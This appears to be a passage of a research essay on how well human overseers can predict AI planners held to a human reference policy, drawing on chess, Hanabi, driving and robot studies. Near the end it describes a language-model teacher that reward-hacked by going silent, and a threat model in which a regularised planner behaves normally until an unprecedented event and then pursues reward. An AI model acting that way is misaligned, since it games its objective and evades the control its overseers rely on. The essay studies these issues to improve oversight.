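The simple model also described the novices' play best. Over 9,892 moves, it assigned the move played a probability about 1.7 times as high as the expert model did (geometric mean). On the frozen boards, people's forecasts gave the actual next move about as much probability as the simple model did. So novices watching other novices expected roughly the right depth of thought. The simple model fitted both the play and the forecasts less well in some unusual games, such as those where completing a line loses.

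This is the most direct evidence on how people forecast moves in a strategic game, but it doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses. The forecasters had the same experience as the players, so they were similar to the players, at the same level and in the same broad group. Nobody asked skilled players to forecast novices' moves, or novices to forecast skilled players' moves. One description of the task has participants judging where a player "should" move, so some may have given advice instead of a forecast.

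### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a logical argument that a forecaster cannot predict every move of a stronger player. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could always predict Deep Blue's exact move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself. A weaker player can still be confident that Deep Blue will win, so the outcome is easier to forecast than the moves that lead to it. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, a novelist who found that he couldn't write a convincing character much more intelligent than himself.

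In a thought experiment from Arbital, you play chess against Deep Blue and, in each position, write down a probability for each of its possible moves. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. At any single move, you assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play much worse. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you have probably missed something and your prospects are worse than you believed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

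The argument rules out only perfect prediction. Someone who foresaw 95% of a stronger player's moves would foresee all of them in only about 13% of games lasting 40 moves, if the misses were independent, and a single miss can decide a game. Strong and weak players also make many of the same moves, so a weaker overseer's average log loss could be quite low even if the few moves they failed to predict were the ones that mattered most. The argument also fails in games simple enough for the observer to know the best play already, such as ordinary noughts and crosses.

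Novices can also forecast results without forecasting moves. Collins and colleagues asked 238 people to estimate the chances of a win or a draw in new games from the rules alone. Their estimates predicted the results of real games between novices about as well as the simple model, which accounted for 72% of the variation.

### Telling human moves from machine moves

*Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024) tested a related ability by having 24 chess players, with an average rating of 1564, guess whether they were facing a person or a program. Each played eight blitz games, two against each of four opponents: a person rated about 1136, the Maia model of 1100-rated players, a weakened Stockfish and Stockfish at full strength. All four opponents took about ten seconds over every move, so participants could not use speed to tell them apart.

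| Opponent | Games in which participants judged it human, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Person | 34 |
| Maia | 33 |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 12 |

Participants called Maia human almost as often as they called the real person human. As Eisma and colleagues acknowledge, playing strength may explain much of the pattern, because participants mostly beat those two opponents and mostly lost to full-strength Stockfish, and a player who is losing badly has reason to suspect a machine. Higher-rated participants were somewhat more likely to take Maia for a person (a correlation of 0.38) and less likely to take full-strength Stockfish for one (−0.37), but with 24 participants neither correlation was statistically significant.

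The participants also thought aloud, and the researchers counted words such as "strange" and "unexpected". Participants used these words most often against the weakened Stockfish, even though the full-strength version played far better than any of them. The weakened version mixes very strong moves with deliberately inferior ones. In Arbital's terms, it is part Deep Blue and part RandomBlue, and an opponent who sees an odd move can't tell whether to fear it or exploit it.

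Words of surprise are only a rough sign that a player failed to predict a move. A player can see the sense in a brilliant move once it appears, or find a move perfectly human, without having predicted it. The experiment shows that people at this level have a sense of what human mistakes look like, and that a model of players several hundred points weaker usually makes mistakes that fit it.

### Familiar people and familiar groups

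Knowing a person is sometimes more useful for predicting their actions than being similar to them, or even being them. Helzer's *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction* reports three studies in which peers often predicted people's future behaviour and achievement more accurately than the people themselves did. Peers were more accurate because they were less overoptimistic. They were no better at judging who would do more and who less, since the two kinds of forecast correlated equally well with what happened. According to the paper's title, the difference comes from the weight given to future aspirations and to past achievement. An observer who relies on someone's record avoids an error that self-knowledge encourages, at least for goals people care about, whereas a dart throw leaves less room for wishful thinking.

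Forecasts of groups are hard to compare with these. Tullis and Feder's participants were judging students on their own courses, a group they knew well, and even in the first round their estimates accounted for only about 30% of the variation in difficulty. But predicting what share of a group will do something is a different task from predicting what one member will do. Someone who knows Ann's policy loses 0.88 bits on each of her moves, yet can forecast how often she will exchange in 1,000 such positions with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, because random variation cancels out in a total. So a person might be good at describing how club players generally behave but poor at guessing what a particular club player will do next.

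### Separating the three hypotheses

The evidence best supports the similarity hypothesis, though only a modest version of it. People predict their own movements slightly better than another person's, and a fairly typical person's own choices are useful evidence about others. The skill hypothesis is right that skill limits how well a person can predict others, since nobody can foresee every move of a much better player, but knowing more than someone doesn't guarantee predicting them well. Familiarity is the hardest to assess because the groups people know best usually consist of people like themselves.

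Chess would be a good place to separate them, though there seems to be no published experiment in which players of different ratings guess the next moves of others across the rating range. The main obstacle is that weak players are less consistent, so everyone will find them harder to predict. Comparing two forecasters on the same moves removes this problem. If one expects q₁ and the other q₂, the difference in their log losses is

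KL(p‖q₁) − KL(p‖q₂),

and the unknown entropy of the player's policy cancels out.

If forecasters rated 1100 and 1900 predict the same games, the similarity hypothesis implies that the weaker forecasters should do better on games by players rated 1100. The skill hypothesis implies that the stronger forecasters should do at least as well on those games and better on games by players rated 1900. This test would not separate similarity from familiarity, because chess sites mostly pair people with opponents near their own rating. Testing coaches would help. If players rated 1900 who teach beginners predicted beginners' moves better than otherwise similar players rated 1900 who don't, the difference would have to come from experience of watching beginners, since neither group plays like beginners.

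## Which reference should a planner use for a particular overseer?

When one person oversees a planner, the developer wants both good results and a low log loss for that person. Let q be the probabilities that the overseer gives to the planner's possible actions, and let λ be the amount of value worth giving up to spare the overseer one nat of surprise. The planner should then maximise

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · log( 1/q(a) ).

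The second sum is the overseer's log loss, which equals H(π) + KL(π‖q). The full objective is therefore that of human-regularised planning with q as the reference, plus a penalty of λ · H(π) for randomness in the plan. The ideal reference is the overseer's own forecast of the system. That forecast may not match any human's behaviour, for example if the overseer expects a chess program never to overlook a capture.

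The extra penalty makes the planner always take the single action with the highest Q(a) + λ log q(a), instead of spreading probability over several actions. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this greedy rule, with a model of human play as q, to train an agent that plays Hanabi with people. They cite a finding by Jacob and colleagues that the greedy version works better in practice when all players share one goal.

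### Ann as the overseer

Suppose Ann oversees a planner in the three-move position and expects it to do what she would do. With λ at 1 and the standard penalty, the Ben-based plan surprises her much more than the Ann-based plan but has a higher expected value. Each cell of the table gives a plan's expected value, followed by Ann's log loss in bits.

| Penalty weight λ | Ann as reference | Average as reference | Ben as reference |
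|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13, 0.92 | 0.52, 2.47 | 0.88, 3.91 |
| 1 | 0.22, 1.29 | 0.70, 3.18 | 0.93, 4.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.36, 1.88 | 0.84, 3.73 | 0.96, 4.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.99, 4.29 | 1.00, 4.32 | 1.00, 4.32 |

At λ = 1, switching the reference from Ann to the average increases value by 0.48 and Ann's surprise by 1.89 bits. Switching from the average to Ben adds another 0.23 in value and 0.91 bits of surprise. Both switches add about 4 bits per unit of value, because the gain comes almost entirely from attacking instead of exchanging, and an attack surprises Ann by 4 bits more than an exchange does. With Ann's forecast as q, the greedy rule makes the same trade all at once, switching from always exchanging to always attacking when λ falls below about 0.36.

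The comparison that makes Ben look like a poor reference for Ann here is unfair, because the Ben-based plan is also much stronger. The planner produces exactly the same plan with Ann as the reference and λ at 0.153 as it does with Ben and λ at 1. In this position, Ben's habits differ from Ann's exactly in the direction of higher value, so weakening the penalty has the same effect as changing the reference.

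The choice of reference matters more when the moves are equally good, because the plan then copies its reference. Suppose the moves are equally good in a second position, where Ann and Ben have the same habits as before. The next table gives Ann's log loss in both positions, with λ set so that all three plans earn 0.93 in the first.

| Reference | λ | Ann's loss, first position (bits) | Ann's loss, equal moves (bits) |
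|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.153 | 4.08 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.316 | 4.07 | 2.38 |
| Ben | 1 | 4.08 | 3.88 |

A well-chosen reference therefore spares the overseer surprising actions that are no better than the expected ones, but it can't make a strong, unexpected move easier to foresee. In practice, the choice of reference matters more if several actions are often about equally good.

### Planning around what the observer expects

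Researchers who work on robots often put the observer's expectations into the planner directly. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, give the example of an automated car that changes lanes with a sharp, precisely calculated movement. Its sensors and steering may make this the best manoeuvre, but a passenger may find it reckless, perhaps because they credit the car with only their own driving ability. An explicable plan, in their definition, minimises

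c(π) + δ(π, π_H),

where c is the cost of the plan, π_H is the plan the person expects, and δ is the distance between the two. The researchers keep the cost term because the expected plan may be very expensive or even impossible for the robot.

They had no formula for δ, so they estimated it from people's judgements. Participants marked each action in a set of plans as explicable or not, and the researchers fitted a model that predicts the share of explicable actions from three simpler distances. These compare the actions in the two plans, the way one action makes the next possible, and the states the plans pass through. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, had also learned such measures from human labels.

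An explicable action can still be hard to predict. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* calls behaviour explicable if it fits any plan the observer expects, while predictable behaviour also narrows down what could come next. Ann might find both an exchange and a wait sensible and still be unable to say which the planner will choose.

*Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tested online how well people could predict the plan of a simulated robot that had to visit five or six targets. Each of the 200 participants saw it visit zero, one or two targets, then guessed the order of the rest. One version of the robot took the shortest route. The other two chose the first one or two targets to make the remaining order obvious, even if that meant a longer route. To plan this way, the robot needs a model of the observer. The paper assumes that people expect a route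 with probability proportional to exp(−β · length), where a larger β means that people expect a more efficient robot.

This model predicted how often people guessed correctly in each layout and condition, with a correlation of 0.87. People who had seen one target predicted best when the robot had planned for an observer who sees one. When people had seen two, the robot that had planned for two was easier to predict than the efficient robot, but not significantly easier than the one that had planned for one. Some participants also found the robot's first moves confusing or frustrating, because making its later actions easier to predict had made the early ones stranger.

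In a second experiment, 14 people worked alongside a physical robot and had to reach its third, fourth and fifth targets before it did. They predicted the order of its targets better and succeeded more often when the robot had planned to make the rest of its route easy to predict after one target, and 12 of the 14 preferred that version. These experiments measured prediction directly, but none of the planners used a model of human behaviour as its reference.

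A developer usually has no direct record of what an overseer expects. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) treats this as the main obstacle to planning around expectations, and suggests learning a model of the person or using a psychological model as a stand-in. A human reference policy would also be a reasonable stand-in if people expect the system to act as they would, but the psychological evidence gives that assumption only modest support.

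### Passengers and their own driving style

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a route in a simulator and return later as passengers. The automated car then drove in four styles: the participant's own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that participants would not recognise their own driving. They scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

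Participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012), though the difference was significant in only two of the four driving tasks. In every task, at least 80% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own driving. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs. The correlation between the style they thought was theirs and their actual style was only 0.40.

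The study measured preference and did not ask participants to predict what the car would do, but it still suggests a problem with an individual reference. A person who expects a car to drive "like me" may believe they keep a longer distance and turn more slowly than they really do. A model that accurately copied their driving would then not match their expectations.

Later work on driving styles has not settled what passengers want. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), simulator participants also misidentified their own style and rated it lower than a passive one. But *Should my automated car drive as I do?* describes earlier studies as agreeing that a car that mimics its driver improves comfort and other aspects of the experience. *MAVERIC* (2023) presents a system that can set a car's style relative to the user's own, for instance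 by making it somewhat less aggressive. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) still assume in *STAGE* that people expect an automated car to closely resemble their own driving.

### Chess agents built for weaker partners

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studies cooperation between strong and weak chess programs. In its "tag team" game, each side has a strong and a weak player, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them makes it. The strong player therefore has to leave positions that its partner can handle. In "hand and brain", the strong player names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move with a piece of that type. The weak player was usually Maia 1100.

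The researchers built three strong players that took account of the weak one, and tested them against teams led by Leela. Playing well with a weaker partner is evidently a different ability from playing well alone. The best player in the tag-team game used models of the other players to look two half-moves ahead. Its team scored 66.5%, but it scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Another player was Maia 1100 with tree search added, much like the human-regularised search of Jacob and colleagues. It scored about 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, but its team scored 60% in hand and brain.

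Hamade and colleagues tested whether a skill-level model is good enough for an individual partner by replacing Maia 1100 with 23 models of particular Lichess players. The strong program predicted each partner's moves using the Maia closest to that player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it beat Leela's team by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the 23 partners. The earlier score of 66.5% came with an exact model of a different partner, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the approximation. A further test used a weak version of Stockfish, set to the same strength as Maia 1100, as the partner. Programs designed for one of these two partners lost when paired with the other, so matching a partner's strength wasn't enough when the style of play differed.

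These experiments measured joint performance, and all the partners were programs. The strong players predicted the weak ones, whereas an overseer has to predict the planner. A planner that anticipates a weak player's moves may still make moves that the player can't predict.

### Hanabi with human partners

Hu and colleagues tested their Hanabi agent with real people. Their reference was an average policy, cloned from about 235,000 games on one website without selecting players. They simulated different skill levels by running a planner with this reference at several penalty weights, since a weaker penalty produced stronger play. They then trained an agent to cooperate with these simulated players, while penalizing it for departing from the human clone, and added search during the games.

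They recruited 56 testers of varied skill. Each was due to play one game with a human expert, one with this agent and one with a simpler agent trained without a human penalty to be the clone's best partner. Testers had no chance to agree on conventions beforehand and did not know who their partner was. The maximum score is 25.

| Testers' own rating of their skill | With human expert | With simpler agent | With human-regularised agent |
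|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 testers | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The difference between the two agents is well within the margin of error, but experts clearly did much better with other experts than with either agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts follow a few well-known conventions, which makes them more predictable to each other. They also point out that these experts tend to play on other websites, so the training data contained few games like theirs. On either explanation, a reference for expert partners should probably come from their own community.

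In a second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They averaged 22.2 points with the human-regularised agent and 21.2 with the simpler one, a suggestive but not statistically significant difference (p = 0.097). As in the chess study, the researchers measured joint performance. Hanabi players have to interpret each other's actions, so a good score probably requires some ability to anticipate a partner's actions, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to predict them.

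More recent studies of cooperation leave the same gap. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) scores Hanabi agents on how well they play with models of human players, and has a separate contest for predicting human actions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), an agent predicted its human partners' movements more accurately when those partners performed better. Both measure how well the system predicts people. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) asked people how predictable their AI partners seemed. Participants rated a partner whose behaviour they could adjust as more effective and enjoyable than one with fixed settings, but not significantly more predictable. These ratings are impressions, and may not match how well participants could forecast their partner's actions.

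### The case for each reference

An average policy suits a developer who doesn't know who the overseer will be, because it needs no information about that person. In Hanabi, an agent with such a reference was a better partner for a mixed group than human experts were. But an average policy also includes habits that a given overseer would never expect, and the planner will often follow them when a position has several good moves.

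A skill-level policy needs only one number about the overseer. The chess-partner results suggest that such a policy is often a usable approximation of an individual, although Hamade and colleagues found that underestimating a partner's skill caused more failures than overestimating it. Agents designed for Maia 1900 always worked with Maia 1100, but agents designed for Maia 1100 sometimes failed with Maia 1900. The researchers think the agents built for weak players took risks to set traps that stronger players avoid. That explanation may not apply to oversight, where nobody is trying to trap anyone. For activities without ratings, varying the penalty weight, as Hu and colleagues did, is a rough way to get several skill levels from one average model.

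An individual policy should fit best if the overseer expects the system to act as they would. But it needs a long record of that person's decisions, becomes outdated as they change, and copies their mistakes. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and Ann plays a certain losing move 20 times as often as the winning one. With λ at 1, the winning move would have to be worth log 20, or about 3.0, more than the losing one for the planner to play them equally often. The difference is only 2, so the planner will usually play the losing move even if its search has found the win. Ann is also the overseer least likely to object, because she expected the blunder.

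Recording the overseer's forecasts instead of their actions would avoid some of these problems. A forecast shows what the overseer expects of the system, including any belief that it is more careful or more skilled than they are. It also gives a probability for every option, not just the single choice an action reveals. But people must spend time making forecasts, and the forecasts may no longer apply once the developer changes the system.

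### Overseers who disagree

If Ann and Ben oversee the same planner, and each expects it to play as they would, the choice of reference mainly determines which of them is more surprised. With λ at 1, the Ann-based plan surprises Ann by 1.29 bits and Ben by 3.53, while the Ben-based plan surprises Ann by 4.08 bits and Ben by 0.64. The average-based plan surprises Ann by 3.18 bits and Ben by 1.58, because the values shift it towards Ben's favourite move.

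The pair's mean log loss is between 2.36 and 2.41 bits in all three cases. Exchanging and attacking each have a mean log loss of 2.32 bits, so no mixture of the two moves can have a lower mean. Waiting has a log loss of 2.74 bits for each member of the pair. The geometric mean of their policies reduces the surprise that comes from wrong expectations, but it gives more probability to waiting, and its plan has a slightly higher mean log loss of 2.43 bits.

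A developer therefore has to decide how much each overseer's surprise should count. If either overseer can halt the system, a plan that splits the surprise evenly may cause fewer needless interruptions. If only Ann can halt it, her expectations should count for more. Announcing the plan in advance may be better still, although Fisac and colleagues note that speech or text can be impractical in places such as busy factories.

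### Overseers who learn the system's habits

An overseer who watches a planner for long enough will replace their first guess with better forecasts, and their log loss will fall towards the entropy of the plan. In the first position, with λ at 1, that entropy is 1.21 bits for the Ann-based plan, 1.30 for the average-based plan and 0.61 for the Ben-based plan. Once Ann knows the planner's habits, the Ben-based plan therefore gives her the lowest log loss, even though it surprised her most at first.

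Learning could be quick in such a simple case. Suppose Ann starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the planner follows the Ben-based plan, and updates by Bayes' rule. Learning then takes her at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, in total. She saves about 0.7 bits per move over the Ann-based plan, so the Ben-based plan requires fewer bits overall after about ten moves. Real overseers update less efficiently, and because chess positions rarely repeat, they would have to learn general tendencies, which takes longer.

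*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) makes a similar point about robots. Someone who sees a robot fly will expect it to fly again when it needs to, even if they hadn't known before that it could. A planner that relies on a fixed model of the observer's expectations will then misjudge what surprises them.

The Hanabi results fit this idea. With the simpler agent, experts averaged 16.9 points in single games and 21.2 in repeated games. With the human-regularised agent, they averaged 19.3 and 22.2. Learning is not the only possible explanation, because the experts in the repeated games knew which agent they were playing with, earned money for each point and were recruited separately.

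Developers can also teach people how a system behaves. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants watch a robot's behaviour in sample environments, then take tests in new ones and receive feedback. The study compares how well participants learn to predict the robot with three kinds of test, including one that uses deliberately wrong examples.

If overseers learn, keeping the planner consistent over time becomes more important than how closely it resembles them at first. Every change to the reference or penalty weight makes some of what they have learned out of date. A planner that keeps adjusting its reference to match Ann's latest games might therefore be harder for her to follow than one with a slightly worse reference that never changes.

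### A foreseeable action can still be harmful

A low log loss doesn't mean that an action is safe. A planner that made the same disastrous move every time would soon have a log loss of nearly zero. Predicting an action helps only if the overseer also recognises the harm and can act in time. Log loss also doesn't distinguish between an unexpected waiting move that is harmless and an unexpected action that can't be undone.

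Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a penalised system became simpler and worse. They trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The original model, Mixtral, served as the reference and also played the student. The researchers gave the teacher a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation instead of fixing a penalty weight. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

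The teacher used much of its budget at the start. Once a conversation contained several empty turns, the reference model gave further empty turns a higher probability, so continued silence used almost none of the budget. Empty turns were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget. A second language model compared the results and rated the original teacher better than the 20-nat version in 89% of cases and more complex or unpredictable in 96%.

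The theory behind the experiment concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns some probability to every computable explanation of the human records and more to simple ones. One explanation is that the trusted person behaves normally until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever earns the most reward. A short program can describe this switch, and the records are consistent with it, so the imitator must give it some probability. A planner that waits for the event can then follow the reward-seeking policy for any length of time while its total divergence from the imitator stays limited. More human records help only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

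Their proof applies to an idealised imitator that nobody could run, so we can't use it to estimate how large the danger is for a particular chess or driving model. But it is relevant to any reference learned from behaviour, including a model of one trusted overseer. Choosing the right person doesn't ensure that the planner stays close to that person in unfamiliar situations.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It considers several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The remaining probability goes to asking for help. If the imitator can't tell whether the trusted person plays like Ann or like Ben, the three moves get probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, and the system asks for help 75% of the time. As long as the true policy is among the models considered, this reference ν never gives an action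 more probability than the person does, so

KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖person).

Limiting divergence from the reference then also limits divergence from the person. Help should be needed less often over time, but there was no practical way to compute such an imitator when the paper appeared. The method also can't remove harm from the trusted person's own mistakes.

### A test that would settle the question

No published study seems to have had overseers give probabilities for the actions of planners built on average, skill-level and individual references. Fisac and colleagues came closest, but their participants guessed a sequence without giving probabilities, and their planners had no human references. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people forecast the next five actions of human players and, in a separate experiment, of scripted agents, but none of these were planners held to a human reference.

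Chess would suit such a test because many players already have long records of their games. The experimenters could recruit overseers across a wide range of ratings and build three planners for each, using an average reference, one matched to the overseer's rating and one trained on the overseer's own games. They would adjust λ separately for each planner until all three played equally well, for example by the average engine evaluation of their moves. Otherwise, a weaker planner might seem more predictable because it made fewer strong, surprising moves. A fourth planner, with a reference trained on the games of another player with the same rating, would show whether any benefit of the individual reference came from modelling that particular overseer.

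Overseers would see a position and divide 100% among the possible moves. The planner's probabilities are known, so the experimenters could calculate the expected log loss of each forecast exactly, without waiting for the planner to choose a move. If overseers know only that they are watching a chess program, one forecast can be scored against all four plans. To prevent infinite losses, the experimenters could mix every forecast with a small uniform probability, fixed in advance. The test should include many positions with several moves of similar value, because the choice of reference matters most there.

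The difference may be small, since knowing a player's identity improves a good chess model's forecasts by roughly 0.1 bits per move over a skill-level model. If the difference between two plans varied with a standard deviation of 1 bit across forecasts, detecting an average of 0.1 bits with 80% power would take about 800 independent forecasts. Collecting 20 from each of 40 overseers wouldn't be enough, because forecasts from the same person aren't fully independent.

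A second stage would assign each overseer to one planner and show them the planner's actual move after every forecast. If the individual reference did best at first but its advantage disappeared with practice, it would mainly be useful for new or occasional overseers. The experimenters could also ask overseers which moves they would want to stop, and compare their answers with an engine's evaluations. This would show whether overseers who forecast a planner's moves more accurately are also better at catching its mistakes.
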